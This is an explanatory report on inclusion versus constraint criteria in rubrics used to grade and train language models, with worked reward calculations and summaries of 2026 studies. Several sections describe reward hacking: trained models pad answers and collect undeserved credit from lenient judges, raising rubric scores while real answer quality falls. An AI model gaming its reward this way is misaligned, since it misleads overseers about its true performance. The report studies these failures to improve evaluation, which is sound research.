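# Inclusion criteria and constraint criteria in grading rubrics: which leave room for answers better than the author's?

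## How does a rubric score an answer, and what two forms can its criteria take?

A grading rubric is a list of written, weighted criteria that a grader uses to score an answer. Rubrics come from education, where they make the grounds for a mark explicit enough that two examiners can give the same one. Developers of language models adopted them for open-ended questions, first to test their models and then to train them. An inclusion criterion requires particular content, such as a recommendation of a named drug. A constraint criterion forbids errors or demands qualities such as clarity, but leaves the content to whoever is answering. A list of required content covers only what its author thought of, so an answer better than the author's may earn no points for its improvements. How far this happens depends on how the rubric is scored.

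*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes three types. Holistic rubrics give one overall mark, analytic rubrics score dimensions such as accuracy and style separately, and atomic rubrics reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. The rubrics in this report are mostly atomic, and each is written for a single prompt. Physicians wrote the ones in HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations.

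Rubrics are used because some questions have no answer key. Training is simpler when a key exists. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model on mathematics problems whose final answers a program could compare with known ones, and on coding problems whose solutions a program could run against test cases. A program can't check replies this way when a patient asks why a winter cough has come back in hot weather. Two sound replies may differ in length, emphasis and advice, so comparing either with a stored model answer would be a poor test of its quality. A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions that another language model can answer one at a time.

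### From marks to a training reward

The method that later researchers treat as standard comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 scientific ones. Because experts are expensive, they had a stronger model write a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. The best version of the method raised HealthBench scores by up to 31 per cent (relative) compared with training on a plain one-to-ten rating. Gunjal and colleagues also point out that training with an answer key is a special case of their method, in which the rubric's only criterion is that the answer match the known one.

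One of the published examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acid blood) should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 780 milliequivalents but recommends only about 150, because rapid correction has its own risks. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents over four hours, 4 for explaining why the correction is partial, 3 for showing the calculation, 3 for using the patient's own figures and 2 for interpreting the base deficit. A seventh item, weighted −1, describes the fault of not mentioning the risks of overcorrection.

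Training runs in a loop. The policy, which is the model in training, writes several answers to the same prompt, sixteen in these experiments. A second model, the judge, reads each answer beside the rubric and marks every criterion as met or not met. The weighted marks add up to one number per answer, the reward. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares the answers with one another. It takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

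$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Answers with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result become less likely. A criterion that all sixteen answers meet, or that all sixteen miss, adds the same amount to every reward, so it does not affect the comparison.

The reward itself is a normalised weighted sum. In the version of Gunjal and colleagues, the weights of the criteria met are divided by the sum of all the weights, which is enough when every weight is positive. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it so that negative weights fit too:

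$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion's text is true of the answer and 0 if not. When a criterion has a positive weight, the answer earns that weight if $g_k$ is 1. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and the answer earns the absolute value of the weight if $g_k$ is 0. The result lies between 0 and 1.

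The bicarbonate rubric has 23 points in all, counted this way. Suppose one answer applies the formula, shows the calculation and uses the patient's figures, but then recommends all 780 milliequivalents at once with no warning. It earns 11 points, a reward of 0.48. Another answer recommends 150, explains why, names the risks and lacks only the remark on the base deficit. It earns 22 − 2 + 1 = 21 points, or 0.91. If the group of sixteen averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15, GRPO gives the first answer about −0.8 and the second about +2.1. (These are the weights printed with the example. For their own weighted-sum runs Gunjal and colleagues set one value per category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, their name for common mistakes.)

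HealthBench instead subtracts the points for every fault found and divides by the positive points alone, so an answer earns nothing for avoiding a fault. The choice of rule changes the reported scores a good deal. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same untrained model at 0.212 under HealthBench's rule and 0.474 under their own. The choice doesn't affect training, though. On any one prompt, with positive points $P$ and negative points $N$, a HealthBench score $s$ becomes $(Ps+N)/(P+N)$ under their rule. This only rescales and shifts the scores, and GRPO's subtraction and division remove both changes.

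A rubric score depends on the judge's marks, and judges make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models. GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used as the judge in their experiments, agreed with the majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent in both fields.

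Faults cause particular confusion because a rubric can express them in two ways. In the judge's instructions for *RubricHub* (2026), a large collection of machine-written rubrics, the criterion "Is overly verbose" counts as met when the answer is verbose, so a good answer leaves it unmet. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, follows the same convention. Its instructions also tell the judge to disregard any part of a negative criterion that describes what a good answer would do. The instructions in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) cover the opposite phrasing, in which a criterion requires the answer to avoid something and passes only if that thing is absent. Both conventions work as long as each criterion's sign matches its wording. "Is overly verbose" at −3 and "is not overly verbose" at +3 have the same effect on the reward.

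### Two forms of criterion

An inclusion criterion requires an answer to contain particular content. For example, the bicarbonate rubric requires a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. Mahmoud and colleagues quote other examples from the rubrics they studied, including that the answer "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy" and that it advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting.

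A constraint criterion leaves the content open. Some constraints are prohibitions, which forbid a fault. For example, a criterion may require that the answer "contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions", that it "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria", or that it does not list a hormonal contraceptive under the non-hormonal ones. Other constraints are required properties, which demand a quality of the answer as a whole, such as being concise or using language that a layperson can follow. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which turns checklist scores into pairs of better and worse answers for training, adds one universal requirement to every checklist at the maximum weight of 100. Part of that requirement is that the answer's tone suit the context, "whether it requires professionalism,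 friendliness, formality, or neutrality."

Neither the grammar of a criterion nor the sign of its weight shows which form it takes. "Does not omit the risks of overcorrection" looks like a prohibition, but an answer can satisfy it only by mentioning the risks, so it is an inclusion criterion written as a double negative. A criterion that gives a negative weight to an omission is also an inclusion criterion. Gunjal and colleagues instructed the model that wrote their rubrics to begin every pitfall with either "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and to give it a weight of −1 or −2. One of their sample pitfalls for physics penalises an answer that does not mention that friction and air resistance are assumed negligible. In the formula, $g$ is 1 when that statement is missing, so $1-g$ is 1 when it is present, and the answer earns the point by including it. A weight of −1 on "does not mention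 X" is therefore equivalent to a weight of +1 on "mentions X". The pitfalls that begin with "Recommends", followed by bad advice, are real prohibitions.

So a rubric can have many negative weights and still consist entirely of required content. Prohibitions can also have positive weights. In the data Mahmoud and colleagues used to train their models, every weight was positive, but some criteria were worded as things the answer avoids.

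A better test is whether two good answers with no content in common could both meet the criterion. If they could, it is a constraint; if not, it is an inclusion criterion. Two replies about the same cough, one on allergy and one on asthma, can both be easy to read and free of false statements. They cannot both recommend the same antihistamine without sharing content. "Does not omit the risks of overcorrection" is an inclusion criterion despite its negative wording, because any two answers that meet it must both mention those risks. A ban on recommending a particular operation is a constraint, even though it names something specific, because answers with nothing in common can all avoid recommending it.

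When a question has only one right answer, all good answers share it whatever the rubric contains, so the test is whether the criterion would force that overlap by itself. "Contains no errors" would not, even if the facts do. Other criteria name a category of content but leave the members open, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X". If the disease has a dozen symptoms, two answers can list different ones and both pass, so the criterion works much like a required property. If it has only three, every passing answer must list the same three, so the criterion is in effect an inclusion criterion. For criteria of this kind, the difference between the two forms is a matter of degree, and classifying a criterion sometimes requires knowing the subject.

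Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) already use a similar test in a working system. In *Eat Your Precision*, they train models with a reward that penalises unnecessary and false sentences, so they need to know which sentences earned each mark. They instruct the judge to list the sentences when a criterion asks for specific content found in particular sentences, and to reply "whole-response" when it concerns tone, organisation, consistency or the absence of something from the answer. The first group corresponds closely to inclusion criteria and the second to constraints.

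### How the labels "presence-based" and "absence-based" differ

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from two 2026 papers that divide criteria into presence-based and absence-based. They define these terms slightly differently, and neither division exactly matches the one above between inclusion and constraint criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what each asks the judge to check. Presence-based criteria reward the answer for containing a topic, a list of items, a specific assertion, a safety disclaimer, or a feature of style. Absence-based criteria cover two categories. One, which they call "constraint", requires that something be absent, so it matches only the prohibitions among constraint criteria as defined above. The other is verified correctness, where the judge has to establish for itself whether the answer is true. Their example,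 a ban on medically incorrect statements, is also a prohibition. They count clear language for a layperson as presence-based, but under the definition above it is a constraint criterion, because it is a required property that two answers with nothing else in common can both have. Style and communication account for about 11 points of the roughly 90 per cent of rubric weight that they report as presence-based.

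Ryu and colleagues classify criteria by their wording. A criterion is absence-based if its text forbids or limits something, including through phrases such as "only X" or "without Y". Format and tone criteria are again presence-based. So is a criterion requiring that an answer "correctly states that X", because the correctness is attached to a required fact. A classifier that looks for truth checks, as in the scheme of Mahmoud and colleagues, could put that criterion in the opposite group. Ryu and colleagues' rules appear in the judge's instructions for one of the methods they compare with their own, a method that gives absence-based criteria more weight during training.

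Ryu and colleagues label a criterion absence-based if it both requires content and forbids something, even when the prohibition is a single clause in a sentence that otherwise lists content. "Recommends about 150 milliequivalents without giving the full dose at once" would therefore count as absence-based. It is an inclusion criterion by the test of the two answers, since no answer can meet it without recommending that dose. Raising the weight of absence-based criteria can therefore also raise the weight of some required content.

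Results for "absence-based" criteria in these papers thus mainly concern prohibitions, though they also cover some required content where the labels follow Ryu and colleagues. They provide little evidence about required properties such as clarity or a fitting tone, which both papers classify as presence-based, along with the facts an answer has to list.

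## What would it mean for a rubric to leave room for an answer better than its author's?

A rubric determines which answers to a question earn full marks. A rubric whose only criterion is "contains no errors" gives full marks to a huge set of answers, many of them dull or evasive. One that requires twenty particular facts gives full marks to a small set of similar answers. Headroom is the room a rubric leaves for answers better than the best its author would have written. It depends on whether those better answers earn full marks, and on whether the author's own answer does.

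Two tests make this exact. Let $s(y)$ be the score of an answer $y$, let $a$ be the best answer the author would have written, and let $b$ be an answer that really is better than $a$, whatever score it gets. The rubric passes the no-penalty test if $b$ loses nothing overall by differing from $a$:

$$s(b)\ge s(a)$$

It passes the higher-score test if $b$ earns more:

$$s(b)>s(a)$$

Strictly, both conditions should hold for every better answer, but a short rubric is unlikely to meet that standard, so in practice one checks them against particular better answers. If the author's own best answer, $a$, earns full marks, no answer can score above it, and the rubric fails the higher-score test whatever its criteria are. It can still pass the no-penalty test if the better answers also earn full marks.

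Published accounts of a good rubric lean towards the stronger test. In *Rubricon*, a method for generating rubrics automatically, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) list headroom as one of three properties a rubric needs. They define it as staying sensitive to meaningful differences in quality among answers from future, stronger models. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes that rewards should vary whenever the sampled answers differ in quality. This condition is slightly weaker than the higher-score test, because rewards can vary and still favour the worse answer.

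*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm, uses "headroom" in another sense. There it means the gap between the best model's score, 0.884, and the 0.987 earned by clinicians' reference replies. That gap measures how far models fall short of the reference, not whether a reply could score above it.

### An invented example: the slow database

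In an invented example, a firm's order page takes four seconds to load, and the firm asks how to get it under half a second. It supplies a log of its database queries. The log shows that the application sends a separate query for each of the 400 orders on the page. One rewritten query could fetch them all.

The rubric's author is a competent engineer who misses this. The author's best answer is to add an index, cache the results, buy two read replicas (copies of the database that share the work of answering queries) and set up monitoring. This would meet the target, but so would the index and the cache alone, so the money for the replicas is wasted. Three other answers come in:

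- The rewrite answer fixes the faulty query and uses the database's built-in monitoring to confirm the result. It meets the target at no cost, and it is better than the author's.
- The vague answer observes that slow databases have many causes and advises the firm to make changes carefully, one at a time.
- The padded answer repeats the author's four measures and adds a false tip. It tells the firm to raise the limit on connections because requests are queuing for one, though the log shows no queue.

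The author might write any of three rubrics. The inclusion rubric gives 3 points for indexing, 3 for caching, 2 for read replicas and 2 for monitoring. The prohibition rubric gives 4 points for avoiding advice that risks data loss, 4 for saying nothing the log contradicts and 2 for proposing no spending beyond what is needed to meet the target. The combined rubric keeps those prohibitions and adds 10 points for a required property, "proposes a fix that meets the target". The table gives each answer's score and, in brackets, the result of GRPO's formula if these four answers made up one training group.

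| Answer | Inclusion rubric (out of 10) | Prohibition rubric (out of 10) | Combined rubric (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's | 10 (+0.99) | 8 (0.00) | 18 (+0.65) |
| Rewrite | 2 (−0.77) | 10 (+0.82) | 20 (+1.17) |
| Vague | 0 (−1.21) | 10 (+0.82) | 10 (−1.43) |
| Padded | 10 (+0.99) | 4 (−1.63) | 14 (−0.39) |

Under the inclusion rubric, the rewrite answer scores 8 points lower than the author's, so the rubric fails both tests. Training on it would make the best of the four answers less likely. It would also promote the padded answer as much as the author's, because no item concerns false statements. Ryu and colleagues describe the incentive to pad in the judge's instructions for one of the methods they compare: under such a rubric, "every extra sentence might satisfy one more presence-based item".

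The prohibition rubric ranks the rewrite answer above the author's, so it passes both tests for that pair. But the vague answer also gets 10, since an answer that recommends nothing in particular can hardly recommend anything dangerous, false or expensive. Tkachenko and colleagues treat this as a defect in individual criteria, and their method deletes any criterion that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy. In one of their worked cases, a question about a friend whose throat is swelling after eating peanuts, the method removed seven criteria, all beginning with "Does not", six of them as "shallow". The rank correlation between the rubric's scores and those of a physician-written rubric then rose from 0.42 to 0.93. This is a single case, chosen for illustration, and the deletions had a drawback, since they also removed a ban on advice that could increase the danger.

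Only the combined rubric ranks all four answers sensibly. The vague answer loses 10 points on the required property because it proposes no fix. The prohibitions then separate the three answers that do propose one.

### Standards that the author's own answer fails

The author scores 18 out of 20 on their own rubric. This is possible because an engineer can know that needless spending is a fault and still not see the cheaper fix. Similarly, a client can specify a bridge that carries forty tonnes on as little steel as possible without being able to design it.

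Inclusion criteria rarely work this way, because they state the content an answer needs. Anyone who reads "recommends read replicas" can meet the criterion by writing the recommendation. *RuACT* (2026), a study from Zhejiang University and Huawei, tested this effect on 100 medical criteria that none of eight sampled answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B, had met. Fresh answers to the same questions met them 1.13 per cent of the time, and 91.25 per cent of the time when the prompt included the criterion. The study did not sort the criteria by form, so it does not directly compare inclusion with constraint. Still, a model that can't find a fix for the database would gain little from reading a constraint criterion such as "proposes a fix that meets the target".

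An inclusion rubric gives credit only for the items on its author's list, so no answer can score higher than one that contains them all. The list may include more than the author would have written unaided, particularly if several experts contributed to it. A fuller answer can then outscore the author's, but only by containing more of the listed items.

Constraints can also shut out better answers. Suppose the log also showed traffic doubling every three months. Read replicas might then be a wise purchase, but an answer that planned ahead by recommending them would lose 2 points for breaking the ban on spending beyond what the target needs. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) call a criterion "rigid" when it is stricter or narrower than the question warrants, so that it predictably penalises good answers. They also check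 for "hackable" rubrics, under which a poor answer could easily earn full marks. The inclusion rubric for the database is both rigid and hackable, since it gives the rewrite answer 2 points and the padded answer 10.

### Ties among the best answers

A fifth answer could be better than the rewrite answer. It would make the same fix, but also write out the new query in full, explain how to test it on a copy of the data, and point out a second page with the same fault. Under the combined rubric it would still score 20, the same as the rewrite answer, because both meet every criterion.

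Both still beat the original author's 18. But suppose the author learns of the rewrite and would now give that answer. The author's best answer then scores 20 and the fifth answer ties with it, so the rubric passes the no-penalty test but fails the higher-score test, even though its criteria have not changed. Headroom depends on the best answer the author could have written, so it shrinks as the author learns to write better ones.

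When a rubric gives two answers the same score, training doesn't favor the better one. If every answer in a group scores 20, GRPO's formula gives each an advantage of zero. If the group also contains weaker answers, training makes the two tied answers more likely by the same amount. This matters especially if mistakes among the top answers do the most damage, as one theory of reward errors holds.

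Such ties are common. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, examined 32,653 groups of eight answers from a training run. In 24.5 per cent of the groups, all eight answers had the same score. Rubrics that every answer satisfied caused nearly all of these ties. Every answer scored 0.8 or more in 95.5 per cent of the tied groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2 per cent. The average spread of scores within a group shrank from 0.073 to 0.064 during the run, even though the researchers were also retraining the model that wrote the rubrics.

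A tie does no harm if the answers are equally good, as eight correct solutions to a simple sum may be. *RuACT* checks whether tied answers differ in quality. It calls a criterion saturated when every sampled answer meets it. During medical training with Qwen3-4B, 35.69 per cent of 122,768 observations were saturated, where an observation is one criterion applied to one group of answers. In a separate check on the untrained model, another judge graded each answer between 0 and 1 on how well it met the criterion, without seeing the pass marks or the other answers. This judge's grades differed within the group for 71 per cent of the saturated criteria. Giving a saturated criterion more weight cannot recover those differences.

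This is the best available evidence that answers of different quality can earn identical marks when criteria are saturated. But some of the 71 per cent may be noise, because any difference between the judge's grades counted. The study also did not test answers better than what the rubric's author would have written. Its answers came from a small model, so few of them are likely to have been that good.

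### What constraints demand of the judge

A judge applying "recommends caching" only has to find the recommendation. "Proposes a fix that meets the target" is much harder to apply, because the judge has to work out whether one rewritten query would bring a four-second page under half a second. "Nothing the log contradicts" requires comparing each claim with the log. "No spending beyond what the target needs" requires some idea of the cheapest fix that would work, which is what the author missed.

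The rubric's headroom makes no difference if the judge also fails to see that the rewrite would work. The judge then withholds the 10 points, and the rewrite answer drops from 20 to 10, well below the author's 18.

Judges also make mistakes on the easier task of checking for required content. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during medical training and had a stronger model delete everything the criterion required, leaving only the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When the general remarks were deleted instead, the figures were 93.1 and 95.0 per cent. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer said only that guidelines differ between regions,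 and the judge passed it. A judge this lenient might give the vague database answer 2 points for monitoring because it advises care. Judges probably do worse on properties such as "meets the target", which are harder to check, but Fan and Yoon did not test these.

Prohibitions are also hard to write. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that an author can list the facts an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way it might mislead, ramble or be subtly wrong. A narrow prohibition misses faults the author did not foresee, while a broad one covers them but leaves the judge to find them.

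### Contradicting, omitting and adding

Better answers depart from an author's list in different ways, and the consequences for the score are not the same.

Some better answers contradict a listed item. Suppose the answer that proposed rewriting the faulty query also told the firm not to buy read replicas, because that query causes all the load. It could meet the item "recommends read replicas" only by giving worse advice. If the item were "mentions read replicas", an answer could earn the points by naming them only to reject them. Where the item is a settled fact, an answer that contradicts it deserves the penalty. The instructions that Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric-writing model include a sample item requiring the answer to identify a non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive test for ureteric stones. If that is right, an answer that names another test is wrong. The penalty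 falls on a better answer only when the item is mistaken or the question has several good answers.

Tkachenko and colleagues encountered the second problem when they had a model compare sample answers with an expert's reference answer and turn the flaws it found into new criteria. The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices, and so risked penalising valid alternatives.

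Other better answers omit a listed item because it is unnecessary. The rewrite answer loses 8 points, 6 of them for not mentioning indexing or caching. It could regain those 6 by adding two unnecessary sentences. This penalty is therefore easier to avoid than the one for contradiction, but training would reward a model for padding its answers. The instructions from Gunjal and colleagues reserve the top weight for content without which an answer is "invalid". By that standard, caching should not be heavily weighted here.

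A score alone does not show whether a reply omitted something by judgement or by oversight. To find out, Rein and colleagues paired replies that missed a criterion with replies that met it, and asked 22 models which was the better message to send, without showing them the criterion. Separately, they showed the models the criterion and asked which reply met it. For 85 per cent of the weight lost on missed criteria, the models could identify the compliant reply when they saw the criterion but had not judged it the better message. The models argued that the omission was right in 39.4 per cent of their written justifications on criteria about practical resources, such as naming a crisis service, compared with 5.3 per cent on criteria about compassionate engagement.

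A model's defence of its own reply is weak evidence that the reply was sound, and Rein and colleagues leave the clinical question open. Some of the resistance was also to the alternative's style. Preference for the compliant reply rose from 10.4 to 34.0 per cent when they substituted one written by another model. Examinations of doctors are a more direct test, because there we have independent knowledge of the expertise of the person who leaves something out.

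Finally, a better answer may contain the whole list and something more. An answer with the author's four measures and the rewritten query would score 10 on the inclusion rubric, the same as the author's, so the rubric passes the no-penalty test for this answer but fails the higher-score test. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) treats an answer's true quality as a function of latent criteria, all of which a rubric should ideally bring out. On that view, the query rewrite is a missing criterion. Adding it to the list would reward this improvement, but the rubric would still give no credit for anything beyond the longer list.

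### When the reference answer must pass

Some methods deliberately prevent a rubric from requiring more than a reference answer achieves. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about images. A language model writes each rubric from the question, the image and a reference answer, and divides the criteria into "essential" and "additional". Before finishing, it must check that the reference answer satisfies every essential criterion. Under its instructions, a failure counts as a construction error, and the failed criterion is "either incorrect or superfluous".

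The rule makes sense because, in this method, failing a single essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero, so one false criterion would leave every correct answer with no reward. Yu and colleagues apply the check only where they have a trustworthy reference. Many of their questions have one correct answer, such as a value on a chart, which no other answer can improve on. The additional criteria are exempt, so an answer can outscore the reference by supplying extra facts that the rubric lists.

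On an open question, the same rule removes the room for a better answer. The database author's answer fails one criterion of the combined rubric, the ban on spending beyond what the target needs. An author who followed the rule would delete that criterion as an error. The rubric would then have 18 points, and the author's answer and the rewrite answer would both earn all of them, because the rewrite answer had scored higher only on the deleted criterion.

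A reference can also score near the maximum when its writer works from a finished rubric. In *DistressBench*, a model drafted most of the reference replies from the clinicians' completed rubrics, and clinicians then revised the drafts with the rubric in view. The references' score of 0.987 shows that the criteria are achievable, but not what clinicians would score without seeing the rubric. Rein and colleagues warn against reading it as a human baseline.

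A weaker rule would require only that some answer, not necessarily the author's, be able to pass every criterion. This would keep most of the protection, because it would still expose impossible or contradictory demands. The leading model on *DistressBench* met every criterion in 40.4 per cent of conversations without having seen the rubrics, which shows that those rubrics can be satisfied. The database author would need answers from other people or models to show the same, since the author's own answer reaches only 18.

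## What happens to answers when a model is trained on rubrics that mostly list content?

Researchers train models on rubrics that mostly list required content. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the criteria for 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt, and found that presence-based criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6 per cent. In HealthBench the shares were 76.1 and 22.5 per cent. The presence-based criteria include some about style, but required content alone makes up about 79 per cent of the weight in the first collection and about two thirds in HealthBench.

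Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the difficulty of foreseeing every fault, which is probably right but can't be the whole explanation. HealthBench's physicians faced the same difficulty and still gave bans on particular faults 14.7 per cent of the weight, almost three times the 5.0 per cent in the training rubrics. The training rubrics came from RubricHub, whose builders generated them automatically from reference answers. A good reference answer contains plenty of content to require but few faults to forbid. HealthBench's scoring also allows penalties, whereas every weight in the RubricHub data is positive.

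### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four separate runs, two on 12,519 medical prompts and two on 19,806 scientific ones. The two runs in each field differed only in the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in one and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in the other. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which took no part in training, then re-marked the answers against the same rubrics. The panel also compared answers without seeing any rubric.

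This design separates two ways a score can rise without the answer improving. The training judge may pass a criterion that the answer does not meet, or the answer may meet the criteria and still be worse because the rubric has no criterion for what went wrong.

The panel is itself a set of language models. Medical and scientific experts marked about 3,200 criteria in each field by hand. Measured against those marks, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weighs passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, scored just over 80, and GPT-4o-mini about 75. The panel therefore matches human experts hardly any better than GPT-OSS-120B does, and when the two disagree, the panel is not always right.

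### Credit for content that is not there

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the training judge's errors by looking, every 25 steps, at the criteria it had newly begun to pass. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science.

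The rise alone doesn't prove that the model was learning to fool the judge, because an unreliable judge passes some criteria by accident. Once the model stops making real progress, these accidents make up a larger share of the newly passed criteria. HealthBench scores are better evidence because a different model graded them. When trained with the weak judge, the medical model rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the training judge's scores kept rising. When trained with the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

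The false passes fall into three types. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model describe the cause of each of 53,447 of them in one sentence and then grouped the sentences:

- In 36.0 per cent, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted some of them. Under the bicarbonate rubric, a judge might pass an answer that gives the right dose and leaves out the four hours.
- In 34.6 per cent, the judge read into the answer something it never stated, such as the reason for a recommendation.
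- In 29.4 per cent, the judge matched too loosely, accepting a related concept or a mention of the general topic in place of the exact claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Each type mainly affects criteria that require content, and each favours an answer that mentions many relevant things without committing to any, so a long list of required items gives a model many chances to receive undeserved points.

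### Better scores, worse answers

A more accurate judge did not solve the problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of models compared the trained model's final answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent when it did not. Both comparisons produced a majority winner on 432 of the 500 prompts, and on 304 of those the panel chose the trained model's answer with the rubric and the untrained model's answer without it.

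The training judge's mistakes cannot explain the result of the first comparison, because the panel applied the rubric itself. On those 304 prompts, the panel ranked the less-liked answer first when it marked carefully by the rubric. This shows that an answer that judges prefer can lose many points by differing from the list. It is not quite a test of headroom, since neither answer was the author's and a model of this size seldom writes one better than the author's.

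The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the exercise with the same trained model on HealthBench's prompts:

| Quality | Medical prompts, untrained | Medical prompts, trained | HealthBench, untrained | HealthBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
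| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Only completeness clearly improved, which is the quality closest to what a list of content measures.

These judges had no rubric, but their instructions put long answers at a disadvantage. They had to rank a long list with several mistakes below a brief answer with none. The scale for factual correctness is also based on the number of errors, so an answer with one or two wrong claims gets a 5 and an answer with three or four gets a 3, however many correct claims it makes. If an answer triples in length and the share of false claims stays the same, its correctness score will fall. This way of marking may be reasonable, since more false statements can do more harm, but it means that part of the 0.85-point drop in correctness comes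 from the answers' added length, which had already lowered their conciseness score.

The effect was much smaller on HealthBench, where the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on 57 per cent of the 718 prompts with a clear winner in both comparisons, against 82 per cent of the 432 such medical prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effect with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That could explain why those rubrics favoured the trained model less, but not why the rubric-free judges were less harsh, because they never saw the rubrics and the model never trained on them. A likelier reason is that the answers grew less on HealthBench, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8.

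Training with a strong judge instead of a weak one removed more than half of the decline in overall quality in both medicine and science. When GPT-5.4 alone rated the answers, quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The rubric is not the only cause of the remaining decline, because the strong judge also passed a fair number of criteria that the whole panel rejected. The decline was smallest in the science run with the strong judge, but even there the trained model won only 37.6 per cent of rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model.

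The evidence has other limits. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. They also didn't train a model on rubrics with more prohibitions, a remedy others have tried, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of listing content. Adding up the points may matter as much as what earns them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also found that a judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model, and that changing only how points were combined shifted the collapse.

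### What the model learned to include

The table breaks down the change by category of criterion. "Met" is the weighted percentage of criteria that the answers satisfied, before and after training. The last column gives HealthBench's weights for comparison.

| What the criterion checks | Share of training weight (%) | Met, untrained (%) | Met, trained (%) | Change (points) | Share of HealthBench weight (%) |
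|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 | +23.4 | 4.7 |
| List of items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 | +18.1 | 12.6 |
| Specific assertion | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 | +12.5 | 31.6 |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 | +34.9 | 18.6 |
| Style and communication | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 | +5.7 | 8.6 |
| Verified correctness | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 | +2.9 | 7.8 |
| Absence of a fault | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 | −6.3 | 14.7 |

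Overall, scores on presence-based criteria rose by 14.9 points and scores on absence-based criteria fell by 2.0. The fall came entirely from criteria that ban particular faults, such as inventing eligibility criteria. Scores on verified correctness improved slightly, which is surprising because the judges gave lower ratings for factual correctness. These criteria carry less than 4 per cent of the weight, though, so either result could be noise.

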